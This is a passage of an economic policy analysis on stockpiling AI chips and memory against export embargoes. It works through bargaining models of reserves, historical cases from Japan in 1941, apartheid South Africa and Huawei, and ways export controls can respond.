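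It is less clear how quickly chips become outdated for serving models. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory speed, which limits how fast a chip can generate text, doubles only about every 3.3 years in Nvidia's chips, less than half as fast as processing power. By that measure, an old chip falls behind slowly. But Epoch AI, whose index accounts for memory and the links between chips, estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while processing power grew 2.6-fold. The newest systems seem to have improved most at running agents, which is the work now growing fastest.

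Demand from users can also grow quickly. If each task uses more tokens, as Zhu finds, serving the same number of users takes more chips, and *N* in the cover-time formula rises. After a cut-off, a company with one fleet would have to choose between keeping its customers and training its next model.

### Chips in a warehouse

A stored chip avoids heat and constant load, but its owner loses the income it could have earned. According to Zeoli's figures, an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, could earn $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second. A firm that stored it for those two years would have given up $50,300, more than it paid for the chip.

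Waiting is even worse for a project that competes at the frontier. If the frontier doubles every six months, a chip stored for a year contributes only a quarter as much, relative to the frontier, as it would have if installed immediately. This makes buying early more attractive than holding chips back, and it fits the evidence that most of China's H20s went straight into data centres.

Spares are the main exception, and a project needs few of them. A fleet of one million chips that loses 1% to 3% a year needs 50,000 to 150,000 spares for five years. The operator can use even these to serve users until they are needed to replace broken training chips.

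A project may also have to store chips because it lacks electricity or permission to install them, as with the H200s held up in Hong Kong. If Nvidia's chips keep improving at the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the processing power of those H200s relative to a new chip will fall by 38% with every year of delay.

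## When does a reserve weaken the threat of an embargo?

A reserve defeats the threat of an embargo once it lasts long enough that the embargo would hurt the sender as much as the target. It can do this even if it would run out well before the embargo ended. Economists developed most of the theory in the 1970s and 1980s with oil in mind, and parts of it are wrong for AI chips.

### A bargaining model

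Suppose a sender threatens to cut off supply for *D* months, and the target's reserve has a cover time of *T* months. The target loses nothing while the reserve lasts and *v* for each month after that, so its total loss is

*A* = *v* × max(0, *D* − *T*).

The sender loses *c* a month from the first day, mainly in its firms' sales, for a total of *B* = *cD*.

Both sides would do better if the target made a concession and the sender dropped the threat. Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, works out the size of that concession with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics for splitting the gains from a deal. If the target gives up something worth *x*, it is better off by *A* − *x* than under an embargo, and the sender is better off by *B* + *x*. The rule picks the *x* that makes the product of these two gains as large as possible,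 which is

*x* = ½(*A* − *B*).

Kranz assumes that a sender makes a threat only if *x* is above zero. The crisis in that model has no set length, so the formula for *A* adds a length.

In a hypothetical year-long embargo, the target loses $10 billion for each month without supply, and the sender loses $2 billion a month.

| Cover time (months) | Target's loss ($ billion) | Sender's loss ($ billion) | Concession ($ billion) |
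|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 24 | 48 |
| 3 | 90 | 24 | 33 |
| 6 | 60 | 24 | 18 |
| 9 | 30 | 24 | 3 |
| 9.6 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

Every month of cover saves the target $5 billion in concessions, until the threat stops working at 9.6 months. In general, that happens at

*T* = *D*(1 − *c*/*v*).

More cover than this would still protect the target if the embargo went ahead, but the sender already has no reason to threaten one.

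The ratio of *c* to *v* varies widely between pairs of countries. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, simulated a complete break in trade between every pair of 80 economies. In the median pair, one side's loss, as a share of its own economy, was more than four times the other's. At a ratio of four, the weaker side would need a reserve covering three-quarters of the embargo. In nearly three in ten pairs the ratio was at least ten, which raises the requirement to at least 90%. An embargo on only one product could have a very different ratio, depending on how badly the target needs the product and how much the sender earns from it.

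A patient sender can also threaten a longer embargo. In the example, a target with a full year's reserve is safe from a one-year embargo, but it would have to make concessions if the sender could credibly threaten one of more than 15 months. The sender would then have to bear its own losses for a year before the target felt any. The reserve's protection therefore depends on how long the sender will accept those losses, and a government that faces an election or angry exporters may not accept them for long.

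Public resolve can replace part of a reserve. Kranz measures both sides' losses as political pressure and assumes that a country with a strong norm against yielding to coercion can lose some supply before any pressure builds. If the target's public will tolerate losing a fifth of the supply, the reserve the country needs in the example falls from 9.6 months to 7.2.

### How to use a reserve during an embargo

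The formula for *A* assumes that the target uses its reserve at the normal rate until it runs out, and then has no supply. A sensible government would ration the reserve from the start, because the first cuts fall on the least important uses. Suppose the harm rises with the square of the shortage, so that losing half the supply does a quarter of the damage of losing all of it. Stretching a six-month reserve over the year at half the normal rate then reduces the target's loss from $60 billion to $30 billion and the concession from $18 billion to $3 billion. With rationing, 6.6 months of cover would be enough to defeat the threat.

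This calculation assumes the target knows when the embargo will end. If it doesn't, it may use its reserve too fast and run out, or too slowly and suffer needless shortages. Suppose the embargo has a one-in-ten chance of ending each month, and anything left over afterwards is worthless. If the benefit of supply rises with the logarithm of the amount used, the target should use a tenth of its remaining stock each month. Leftover oil would still be valuable, so an oil importer should use less than a tenth each month.

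*Embargo Threats and the Management of Emergency Reserves* (Bergstrom, Loury and Persson, 1985) examines how a country under threat of an embargo can manage its reserves. *Optimal management of strategic reserves of nonrenewable natural resources* (Bahel, 2011) studies an oil importer that knows neither when embargoes will come nor how long they will last. The importer's target level of reserves declines over time, and it can fund research into a substitute that would end its dependence. Bahel finds that the incentive for this research grows as the reserve runs down.

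A substitute limits how much the sender can gain by prolonging the embargo. If the target in the example could replace the imports after eight months, a longer embargo would add only to the sender's costs. The most effective threat would then be an eight-month embargo, and a reserve of 6.4 months would defeat it.

Bahel's result also implies that an ample reserve weakens the incentive to develop a substitute. China's experience with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is consistent with this, since the memory maker CXMT used few wafers for HBM while Huawei still had millions of foreign stacks. But CXMT also earned more from ordinary memory than from HBM, so the reserve may have had little effect on its decision.

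### Stockpiling against a cartel

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1977), in *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices*, asked whether importers could use a stockpile to hold down a cartel's prices. They wrote soon after the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 and treated an embargo as an infinitely high price.

Their simplest model has two periods. The cartel sets a price, consumers buy what they want at that price, and the importing government buys an extra amount *S* to store. In the second period the cartel sets a new price and the government releases its stock. If consumers would use *K* units when the good was free, and each unit of price lowers their demand by *a*, the cartel's best price in the second period is

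*p*₂ = (*K* − *S*) / 2*a*.

Without a stockpile, the later price would be *K*/2*a*, and storing a quarter of *K* lowers it by a quarter. With interest at 5%, the importer does best to store 27.6% of *K*, which lowers the later price by the same percentage. The cartel anticipates this and raises its first price by 3.4%. Consumers still gain 7.7% overall after paying for the stockpile, and the cartel's revenue rises by 6%.

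The cartel gains because the stockpile brings sales forward. By charging its usual price in both periods, the cartel could always earn at least as much as before and get some of the money sooner, so in this model a seller never loses when its customer stockpiles.

That result implies a conflict between sellers and governments under export controls. A cartel that restricts its own sales avoids this conflict because it is both the seller and the one imposing the restriction. Nvidia, Samsung and ASML earned money when customers rushed to buy before each deadline, while the governments imposing the controls lost leverage.

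Nichols and Zeckhauser also consider binding commitments, and the outcome depends heavily on which side can make them. If the cartel can credibly threaten to sell nothing in the second period unless the importer buys as instructed, the importer ends up worse off than if stockpiling were impossible. If the importer can credibly commit itself, it captures all the gains and leaves the cartel no better off than without a stockpile.

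Eaton and Eckstein (1984), in *The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, found that the importer's gain can easily become a loss. If the cartel sets its initial price at the same time as the government chooses its stockpile, the cartel anticipates the stockpiling and raises that price so much that the importer loses overall. The same happens if the cartel values each extra dollar less as it gets richer. The government still stockpiles because its decision can no longer change the initial price, even though it would have been better off with no storage at all.

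Their objection concerns price, which matters less in a dispute over access. An importer that pays somewhat more for its reserve can still gain overall if the reserve spares it a large concession. Crawford, Sobel and Takahashi (1984), in *Bargaining, Strategic Reserves, and International Trade in Exhaustible Resources*, link price to access. In their framework, no court can enforce a long-term supply contract across borders, and a country's ability to withstand an embargo influences the terms on which it buys oil. A reserve can therefore pay for itself through better terms even if nobody ever imposes an embargo.

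### Learning to produce at home

A threatened country can also prepare by making the product itself before it has to. Arad and Hillman, in *Embargo Threat, Learning and Departure from Comparative Advantage*, consider a country that can import a good more cheaply than it can make it, but whose producers get better with practice. If an embargo forces the country to make everything at home, its earlier practice lowers the cost. It should therefore raise current production until the extra cost of making one more unit instead of importing it equals the expected saving later.

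Suppose a domestically made chip costs $5,000 more than an imported one, and the country would need a million domestic chips under an embargo. If the practice gained from making one chip now lowers the later cost of every chip by one cent, making that chip saves $10,000 in an embargo. It is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an embargo is above 50%. If the practice lowered later costs by two cents per chip, a 25% chance would be enough.

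Companies won't do this on their own, because what one firm learns spreads to the whole industry. A firm would be sure to lose money now and could at best expect to break even later. Arad and Hillman recommend a subsidy equal to the difference between the domestic production cost and the import price. They prefer this to a tariff, which would also make the product more expensive for its users.

By that standard, China's refusal to admit most of the H200s in Hong Kong is an inefficient way to support Huawei, because it denies computing power to Chinese AI developers, which a production subsidy would not do. But a subsidy could not have produced many more Ascend chips in 2026, when Huawei was short of memory. It also would not by itself have made developers adapt their software to Chinese chips, a kind of learning that Arad and Hillman's model leaves out.

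They deliberately ignored storage. Their main example was Israel's choice between building and importing warplanes, and they reasoned that military equipment stores badly because it needs spare parts and becomes obsolete. AI chips and chipmaking machines have the same two weaknesses. In *Uncertainty, Risk Aversion, and Optimal Defense Against Interruptions in Supply*, the economist Martin McGuire instead compares reserves, home production and idle standby factories in one model, and shows that the best mix depends on how risk-averse the country is.

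### Why an advance threat defeats itself

To win a concession, a sender has to tell the target what it will do and leave time for an answer. The target can use that time to buy more, which gives it good reason to prolong the talks. If it can import one and a half times its normal need, each month of negotiation adds half a month of supply to its reserve. In the example, six months of talks would add three months of supply and reduce the concession from $48 billion to $33 billion.

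Buying can go much faster when the goods are small and the seller is willing. If Huawei got 80% of the estimated seven million HBM stacks that Chinese firms rushed to buy in December 2024, it gained in four weeks enough memory to last about 11 months at its 2025 rate of use.

A surprise embargo avoids this, but it gives the target no chance to yield beforehand. It suits a sender that wants to deny the target the goods. A sender that wants something in return can still offer to lift the embargo later, but by then the sender is already bearing the costs.

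Even a surprise embargo is less effective if the sender has used embargoes before. Smith (1988) argues in *East-West Trade, Embargoes, and Expectations* that embargoes work best for a country with a reputation for not using them, because its trading partners have not prepared. Smith thought the United States had the worst combination, a reputation for imposing embargoes that didn't work. Soviet planners seem to have responded in the 1970s by reducing their reliance on Western technology, though not on Western grain.

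Customers who doubt future supply may also leave permanently. Gerlagh and Liski (2014) show that when only the seller knows how much of a resource is left, buyers may switch to an alternative while the remaining stock would still be valuable to them. Uncertainty about export licences could have a similar effect on chip buyers. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu began testing chips from other makers while they still had Nvidia chips in stock.

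### Should a target hide its reserve or display it?

A reserve can prevent a threat only if the sender knows about it. Suppose the target in the example has nine months of cover but the sender believes it has two. The sender expects an embargo to cost the target $100 billion and demands a concession worth $38 billion. The target knows the embargo would cost it only $30 billion, so it refuses. If the sender carries out the threat for the full year, the two sides lose a combined $54 billion. If the sender had known the size of the reserve, they would have settled on a concession worth $3 billion.

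Targets nevertheless have reasons for secrecy. A sender that sees a reserve growing may impose the embargo early, before the reserve is large enough to matter. The target would do best to build the reserve in secret and reveal it once it is complete. Even then, Huawei would have found it hard to reveal much of its stock, which included TSMC dies that American rules barred the company from buying. Publishing an inventory would have helped investigators find the suppliers.

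A target that wants to deter an embargo can also exaggerate its reserve. After the H20 ban, Chinese executives said their Nvidia chips would last until early 2026, but they would have had good reason to say so even with far fewer chips in stock. A sender should give such statements little weight unless the target lets someone count the chips.

The target can also misjudge the sender. The Hoover Institution (2025) warned that Beijing might think American economic threats were a bluff, or expect other countries or the American public to demand a return to normal after a few months. In the example, a target with three months of cover that expects the sender to give up after three months sees no reason to concede. If the sender maintains the embargo for a year, the target loses $90 billion. Showing the reserve would not prevent this mistake, because the disagreement is about *D* rather than *T*.

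Ahn (2007), in *The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve and Cartel Deterrence*, shows how a large enough visible reserve could deter oil producers indefinitely. Whenever the oil cartel OPEC cuts production to raise prices, the United States releases oil from its government stockpile, which lowers prices and OPEC's profit. OPEC knows that the stockpile allows only a limited number of releases, so the stockpile has to be big enough that OPEC would rather cooperate than wait for it to run out.

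The stockpile also has to grow with demand to keep covering the same length of time. If demand grows at a rate *g*, the holder must add a fraction e^*g* − 1 of the stock each year. That is about 3% for oil demand growing at 3% a year, but 300% for an AI project whose need for chips quadruples every year. Without these additions, the project's six-month supply would cover only about six weeks of demand a year later. Revealing a chip stockpile therefore deters an embargo for much less time than revealing an oil stockpile.

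### Public and private stocks

Companies store some of what they need because a shortage would hurt them. Whether they store enough depends on who else benefits. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's model, the government buys at a high price and sells for 30% less, which no private trader would do. They also point out that if a larger stock makes an embargo less likely, every user benefits, including those who stored nothing. Private stocks would then be too small. In the bargaining example, one more month of national cover reduces the concession by $5 billion, but a company that pays for part of that month cannot charge the others who benefit.

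Dresch (1984), in *U.S. Strategic Stockpile Policy*, takes the opposite view of minerals for wartime. Private speculators would buy minerals in peacetime, hoping to sell them at high prices in a war. If the government builds its own stock, speculators expect lower wartime prices and hold less. Total stocks then rise by less than the government adds, unless its stock is already so large that speculators hold none. Suppose private firms hold four months of supply and the government adds six. If the firms then cut their stocks to one month, the country has seven months of supply instead of ten.

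Dresch's case depends on speculators trusting the government not to seize their stocks or control prices in a war, and Dresch concedes that this trust may be impossible to secure. That trust is especially doubtful for AI chips in China, where the government already decides which companies may import H200s. A firm that expects officials to take its spare chips in an emergency has little reason to keep any. It can protect itself by installing the chips at once, which adds to the other reasons for buying early rather than building a reserve.

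Governments may also use their stocks badly. Murphy and Oliveira blame the poor record of America's oil reserve mainly on politicians who hoard it during crises and on slow procedures for selling it. They propose selling options on the oil, so that private traders would trigger its release. In the bargaining model, a reserve that officials won't release gives no protection, and a sender that expects them to hesitate has less reason to hold back. Dresch warns that a government with a very large stock may instead underestimate the cost of a conflict and take more risks.

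Countries, like companies, tend to stockpile too little when they act separately. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's model, two equal importers acting separately hold less than 60% of the stock that one united importer would hold, because each benefits from the other's purchases. In *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (2025), Freymann, Stinson and colleagues propose that the United States and its allies share a minerals stockpile.

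### Why chips differ from oil

Oil is much the same whoever sells it, so an embargoed country can usually buy from someone else. For this reason, Ahn assumes that OPEC can't single out one buyer. AEI, a Washington think tank, regards the fear of an embargo as an outdated reason for a government oil stockpile. But advanced chips come from very few suppliers, and a government can license their sale customer by customer. Smith judged in 1988 that an embargo on supercomputers was more likely to succeed than one on grain or oil. An oil model will therefore tend to underestimate how much a chip embargo can hurt a target with no reserve.

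It will also place the harm too early. A data centre that can't get new chips can keep running the ones it has, whereas a car can't run without oil. The target loses the growth that new chips would have allowed, and this loss starts near zero and builds up. Suppose the monthly loss rises steadily, so that a year's embargo still costs the target $120 billion in total. An embargo shorter than 2.4 months would then cost the sender more than the target, even if the target had no reserve. A reserve of 6.6 months would defeat the threat of a year's embargo, compared with 9.6 months if the full harm began as soon as the reserve ran out. However, chips lose value in storage faster than oil does, so the target would have to keep replacing that reserve.

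A chip reserve can reduce the harm from an embargo, but it gives its holder no way to punish whoever imposed it. In Ahn's model, releasing oil from the American stockpile lowers the world price and so costs OPEC money. But if Chinese firms used their stored Nvidia chips, Nvidia's earnings elsewhere would barely change.

The largest difference is in what the sender wants. Bargaining models assume that the sender would rather have a concession than an embargo. The American government has sometimes treated its controls that way, as when it eased its limits on chip-design software in return for rare-earth magnets. But it may think that slowing Chinese AI is worth more than Nvidia's lost sales. Its *c* would then be negative, and it would impose the embargo even if it expected no concession. No reserve could deter it, though the target's stock would still delay the harm and might give Chinese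 factories time to develop a replacement.

Of the goods in this case, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most like oil, because production uses it up. But an oil model leaves out the learning that Arad and Hillman describe, since an embargo doesn't make an importer better at producing oil. A memory maker that has to produce HBM improves with every batch, so the country that imposed the embargo may not get its customers back when it lifts the ban.

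## What happened when earlier buyers stockpiled before an embargo?

Japan had less than two years of oil in 1941, and its leaders went to war. In the bargaining model, a target with too small a reserve makes concessions instead. South Africa also stored oil, but covert purchases and fuel made from coal probably did more to get it through the apartheid-era oil embargo. Huawei ran short of phone chips within months of being cut off from suppliers in 2020, and it took almost three years to introduce a Chinese-made replacement.

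### Japan's oil in 1941

Japan imported more than 90% of its oil, most of it from the United States. It had built up a reserve of about 54 million barrels, including 29 million for the navy, according to CIMSEC, a website on naval affairs. A postwar official history, *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, puts the oil stored in Japan in late 1941 at 8.4 million tons, roughly the same amount.

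From late 1940, Japan's government bought another 660 million yen worth of critical materials while it still could, according to Teiichi Suzuki's *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* (1941). These purchases fell short of military needs because Japan lacked gold, ships and storage space, according to the Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941).

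In late July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, which left Japan without dollars to buy American oil. Britain and the Netherlands, which controlled the oil of the East Indies, supported the freeze. Some historians think Roosevelt meant to let some oil through and that officials went further, but Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate.

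How long the reserve would last depended on whether Japan went to war. Japan used about 32 million barrels in 1941 and made only three million barrels of synthetic fuel a year, so at those rates the stock would have lasted about 22 months. The US Army historian Louis Morton writes in *Japan's Decision for War* that the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. Suzuki was more pessimistic, warning in early September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use.

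Suzuki may have left out some of the military's oil, as his board had done in July. The board found that, excluding stocks already issued to the armed forces, Japan had about four months' supply of its best crude oil, six weeks' of heavy oil and ten days' of light oil.

Japan's leaders used the time to negotiate with Washington while they prepared to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. On 30 October Suzuki gave them a forecast for a war beginning in December. The table shows his forecast in millions of tons, with the yearly use his figures imply.

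| Year of war | New supply | Use | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

Without new supply, the reserve would have lasted about 16 months at these rates, so the plan required Japan to capture the oil fields within four or five months. Even then, Japan would have only 11 days of oil left at the end of the second year.

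That margin was too small to allow a delay. If Japan had waited from December until March, it would have used about 1.1 million more tons of oil before the fighting started, seven times what the forecast left at the end of the second year. Suzuki expected such a delay to leave Japan without enough oil to keep fighting by the middle of the second year.

Oil was only one of Japan's reasons to go to war quickly, and a much larger oil reserve would have left the others in place. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* (1941), Nagano warned that Japan would find it hard to oppose American forces by the second half of 1942. The army and navy also wanted to finish most of the southern campaign by mid-March, in case the Soviet Union attacked from the north. A study for government and military leaders, *Conclusions Reached After Study of "The Outline for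 the Execution"* (1941), estimated that the Allies were adding about 4,000 soldiers a month in the Philippines and Malaya. It recommended war by early December at the latest.

The shortage also gave some leaders a reason to settle. Morton reports that Nagano at first advised dropping the alliance with Germany and reaching an agreement with the United States. Washington wanted Japanese troops out of China. In mid-October the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, urged the war minister, Hideki Tojo, to "give in for a time", but Tojo refused. Konoye resigned, Tojo replaced him, and Japan attacked in December.

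In the bargaining model, the target can only concede or endure the embargo, but Japan could also try to take the oil by force. Its reserve made that possible. With a few weeks of fuel, Japan could not have kept fighting until the captured fields were producing. It could have waited if it had ten years of fuel, though its commanders would still have worried about American rearmament. A reserve of a year or two may therefore have been especially dangerous, because it was enough to start a war but not enough to make waiting safe.

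Japan captured the oil fields but could not keep shipping the oil home. Its planners had expected to replace the ships they lost, but by the end of the second year losses exceeded construction. In autumn 1943, American submarines shifted their attacks to Japan's oil shipping lanes. Shipments to the home islands fell from about 1.75 million barrels a month in August 1943 to 300,000 in October 1944, according to Financial History (2020), and had almost stopped by April 1945.

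### South Africa's oil under apartheid

The size of South Africa's oil reserve was a state secret. Unofficial estimates put it at two or three years of supply. Anti-apartheid campaigners called those estimates considerably exaggerated in a text held in the archives of Britain's Anti-Apartheid Movement, but they had a reason to play the reserve down, because they were arguing that an embargo would soon bring the economy to a halt. They also wrote that the country imported 98% of its oil and made the rest from coal at a small plant.

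The government hid much of its oil in four coal mines around the inland town of Ogies, the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian later reported. It piped the oil from the port of Durban and poured it straight into the mines. Three were disused, but the fourth and largest was still producing coal when the state's Strategic Fuel Fund bought it. Everyone who worked at the site needed top-level security clearance, and a man who worked at a nearby mine and drove past the control centre every day still did not know in 1989 what it was for.

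Without a figure for the stock, nobody outside the government could calculate how long it would last. But South Africa had two ways to make the reserve last longer. One was to make more fuel from coal, and the state-backed company Sasol built large plants for this in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Wits University (2026), South Africa now uses about 600,000 barrels of liquid fuel a day, of which Sasol makes about 150,000. At those rates, a stock of eight million barrels would last 13 days without Sasol and 18 days with it.

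Covert purchases also made the reserve last longer, and may have supplied more oil than coal did. The oil embargo was voluntary, and private traders and some governments kept selling to South Africa throughout. If coal covered a quarter of the country's needs and secret cargoes another 65% (an invented figure), a one-year reserve would last ten years. The government also threatened to ration petrol and lower speed limits, which would have stretched the reserve further.

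The embargo made oil more expensive for South Africa but never cut off the supply, so the government did not have to choose between ending apartheid and running out of fuel. By the time it negotiated an end to apartheid in the early 1990s, it had also faced years of resistance at home and many other sanctions. No one can say from the oil embargo alone what a shortage would have achieved.

The reserve's contribution is also hard to judge. If covert cargoes arrived steadily, the government may have needed the stored oil only as insurance against a bad month. The reserve would still have helped protect the country during the years Sasol took to build its plants. But fuel made from coal never replaced imported oil. A South African government (2013) policy document still planned for a crude oil reserve, set with the country's synthetic fuel capacity in mind.

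The state did not keep a large stock after the threat passed. Wits University puts the reserve at only about eight million barrels. Semafor's *South Africa plans major fuel stockpile to buffer against energy shocks* (2026) reports that new draft rules would require the state and private companies to together hold up to 81 days of supply, the biggest buildup since apartheid.

### Huawei's phone chips, 2019–2023

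Huawei had well over a year to prepare. Washington put the company on the Entity List in May 2019 (Global Times, 2020). A year later it applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chips, which barred TSMC from making the company's Kirin phone processors. The ban took effect on 15 September 2020, four months after its announcement, but TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei says supply of flagship chipsets to end under US sanctions* (2020). From then until the ban took effect, Huawei could only collect chips it had already ordered.

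Huawei stockpiled chips for its 5G base stations before the embargo. TSMC began making more of them in late 2019 and delivered over two million before the deadline, according to CnTechPost's *TSMC reportedly helped Huawei stockpile 2 million 5G base station chips* (2020), which relays a Bloomberg report. The order was so large that TSMC executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand for 5G.

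For its phones, Huawei reportedly had about ten million Kirin 9000s, its newest chip. A telecoms expert cited by Counterpoint Research thought they would last about half a year. That estimate makes sense only if Huawei kept the chips for its most expensive models. The company shipped 55.8 million phones in the second quarter of 2020, and at that rate ten million chips would have lasted 16 days. An analyst cited in Light Reading's *Huawei will run out of smartphone chips early next year* expected the whole stock of Kirin chips to last until early 2021.

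Base-station chips would last much longer because Huawei needed far fewer of them. CnTechPost reports that the company had enough to last at least through 2021, and Light Reading estimated that it had several years' worth of base-station parts.

Huawei used the ten million Kirin 9000s for a limited run of its Mate 40 phones. Counterpoint Research expected most of the phones to be sold in China because they lacked Google's services. The company also kept some chips for much longer. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* found that the processor in a computer Huawei launched in late 2023 was a TSMC chip packaged in late August 2020, about three weeks before the cut-off.

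Huawei's 2020 results barely show the effect, but only three and a half months of that year came after the cut-off. Revenue grew by 3.8% to $136.7 billion, although the company's chairman said the chip shortage had hurt its phone business (Barrett, 2021, *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off*). The damage is clearer in Huawei's forecast for 2021. It expected to ship 50 to 70 million phones, more than 70% fewer than the 240 million it shipped in 2019. Huawei made that forecast before it sold its budget phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, so the sale doesn't explain the fall. Fab Book, an unsigned online history of chipmaking, says that Huawei dropped out of the world's top five phone makers within a year and launched no new flagship chip for almost three years.

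In August 2023 Huawei returned with the Mate 60 Pro, whose processor SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process. To keep selling flagship phones at the same rate until then, Huawei would have needed about 60 million Kirin 9000s, six times its reported stock. By the end of that period, its phones would have had to compete using three-year-old chips.

The replacement was also less advanced. TSMC's process for the Kirin 9000 fits 171.3 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind*. Six years after the cut-off, SMIC's best process reached only two-thirds of that density, by Epoch AI's estimate.

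Huawei's stockpiled Kirin phone chips probably did little to help SMIC make a replacement. SMIC needed imported machines and experience with its process, which finished chips could not provide. The Kirins did give Huawei a few more months of flagship phone sales, and its stockpiled base-station chips let its network business keep supplying customers after the phone business had begun to shrink.

Huawei's case also provides little evidence about concessions. Washington's main aim was to deny the company advanced chips, so there was no obvious concession that would have restored its supply. Huawei also could not seize a chip factory the way Japan seized oil fields.

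### Why three cases can't settle the question

All three targets faced an embargo. When a large reserve persuades a government not to impose one, the case rarely enters the history of embargoes. Suppose governments consider ten embargoes and drop six because the targets have large reserves. A historian who studied only the other four would conclude that reserves don't prevent embargoes, although they prevented six of the ten. A fair test would have to include embargoes that governments considered and abandoned, which are much harder to find.

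The three targets also differed in more than the size of their reserves. Japan had a powerful navy and oil fields within reach. South Africa could find other sellers, while Huawei depended on one company for its best chips. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that a good is vulnerable to a cut-off when few suppliers control it and buyers have few substitutes. Their example from the First World War is nitrate, which Germany needed for explosives and imported from Chile until the British blockade. By their test, Huawei was more exposed in 2020 than South Africa was in the 1980s. The market for each good may therefore explain the difference in outcomes better than the size of the stockpiles does.

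Huawei's two stocks allow a closer comparison, because the same company faced the same cut-off with a few months' supply of phone chips and more than a year's supply of base-station chips. The phone business shrank first, as you would expect from its shorter supply. This comparison is evidence about how long supplies last, but not about whether a longer-lasting stock would have changed Washington's decision, because both businesses faced the same sanction.

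## How can the sanctioning side respond to stockpiling?

A government has the most power over a stockpile before the seller delivers the goods. It can give buyers less time to stock up, and it can restrict the parts and services a stockpile will need later. It could also require new chips to stop working without a fresh licence, but this would do little about the chips Chinese firms already own. Nvidia and some American officials prefer to keep selling older chips to China to keep the country dependent on American suppliers.

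### Rules that take effect at once

Chinese firms received an estimated seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, after the ban was announced but before it took effect. If Huawei got 80% of them and one package in five failed, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei could make about 560,000 Ascend 910Cs with them, or roughly 450,000 H100-equivalents, which is half of its estimated output for 2026. A ban that took effect immediately might have prevented most of these chips from being made, although smugglers would have replaced some of the memory.

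American law did not require the delay. Most federal agencies have to publish a draft rule, take comments and wait at least 30 days before enforcing the final version, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from these steps. BIS often allows some time anyway, so that companies can read the rule and goods already on their way can arrive.

Comments also help officials find mistakes before a rule can do damage. In November 2026, BIS restricted Chinese firms' use of rented chips abroad without taking comments first. It made the rule public on 16 November, put it into force three days later and will take comments until 19 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes that some of the changes were unexpected and will have major effects on many industries. It suggests that companies comment on how BIS adds up computing power across several sites, but they have to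 comply with the rule in the meantime.

That rule gives certain shipments already on their way 30 days, and gives data centres that already serve Chinese customers 90 days to obtain a licence. The 90 days are less risky than the notice period for HBM, because nobody can store rented computing time. However, a Chinese developer could still use the 90 days to finish training a model, which it would keep afterwards.

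A government could also give notice but limit how much sellers ship in the meantime, for instance to their monthly average over the previous year. This would give companies time to adapt while preventing buyers from getting seven million stacks in four weeks. BIS already caps the number of H200s that Nvidia may ship to China, so it has some experience with volume limits.

Even an immediate rule can't prevent buying that starts before the announcement. Signals from American officials gave HBM buyers nine months' warning, and legislation can give even more. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill in 2025 to control remote access, and that the House had passed it before BIS issued its own rule. Officials also sometimes warn buyers directly. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China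 advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said in late November that Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. That gave any Chinese firm that believed him a reason to buy sooner.

Coordinating with allies makes secrecy harder, but acting alone leaves allied sellers free to deliver. When Washington acted first in October 2022, ASML could keep delivering its advanced immersion DUV machines for another 15 months. If Washington had waited for the Dutch and Japanese governments, more officials would have known about the plan, and a leak could have started a rush to buy. The better choice depends on how fast the seller can deliver. ASML took about 18 months to fill an order, so a leak a few months ahead would have added few machines, and waiting for the allies would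 probably have been worthwhile. Samsung could deliver millions of HBM stacks within weeks, so acting quickly matters more for HBM.

A sudden rule can also cause a diplomatic dispute. ABC News reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China.

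### Cutting off what a stockpile still needs

The sanctioning side doesn't have to restrict every part. The ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was enough by itself to limit how many of its best chips Huawei could build with the logic dies it already had. A ban on spare parts or servicing for lithography machines could similarly limit Chinese factories' use of the machines they already have.

Small parts are harder to control than machines. ASML knows where it installed each lithography machine, but a smuggler can hide a box of sensors, and a factory can cheaply store several years' supply. Factories that make chips for cars may also need the same parts. A ban that covered these factories would cost suppliers those sales as well, while a ban that exempted them would let them pass parts on to sanctioned factories.

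The November rule also makes it harder for Huawei to obtain logic dies through a shell company, as it reportedly did from TSMC. BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip. Morrison Foerster explains that chip factories and packaging companies now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption. The change can't affect the dies TSMC has already delivered.

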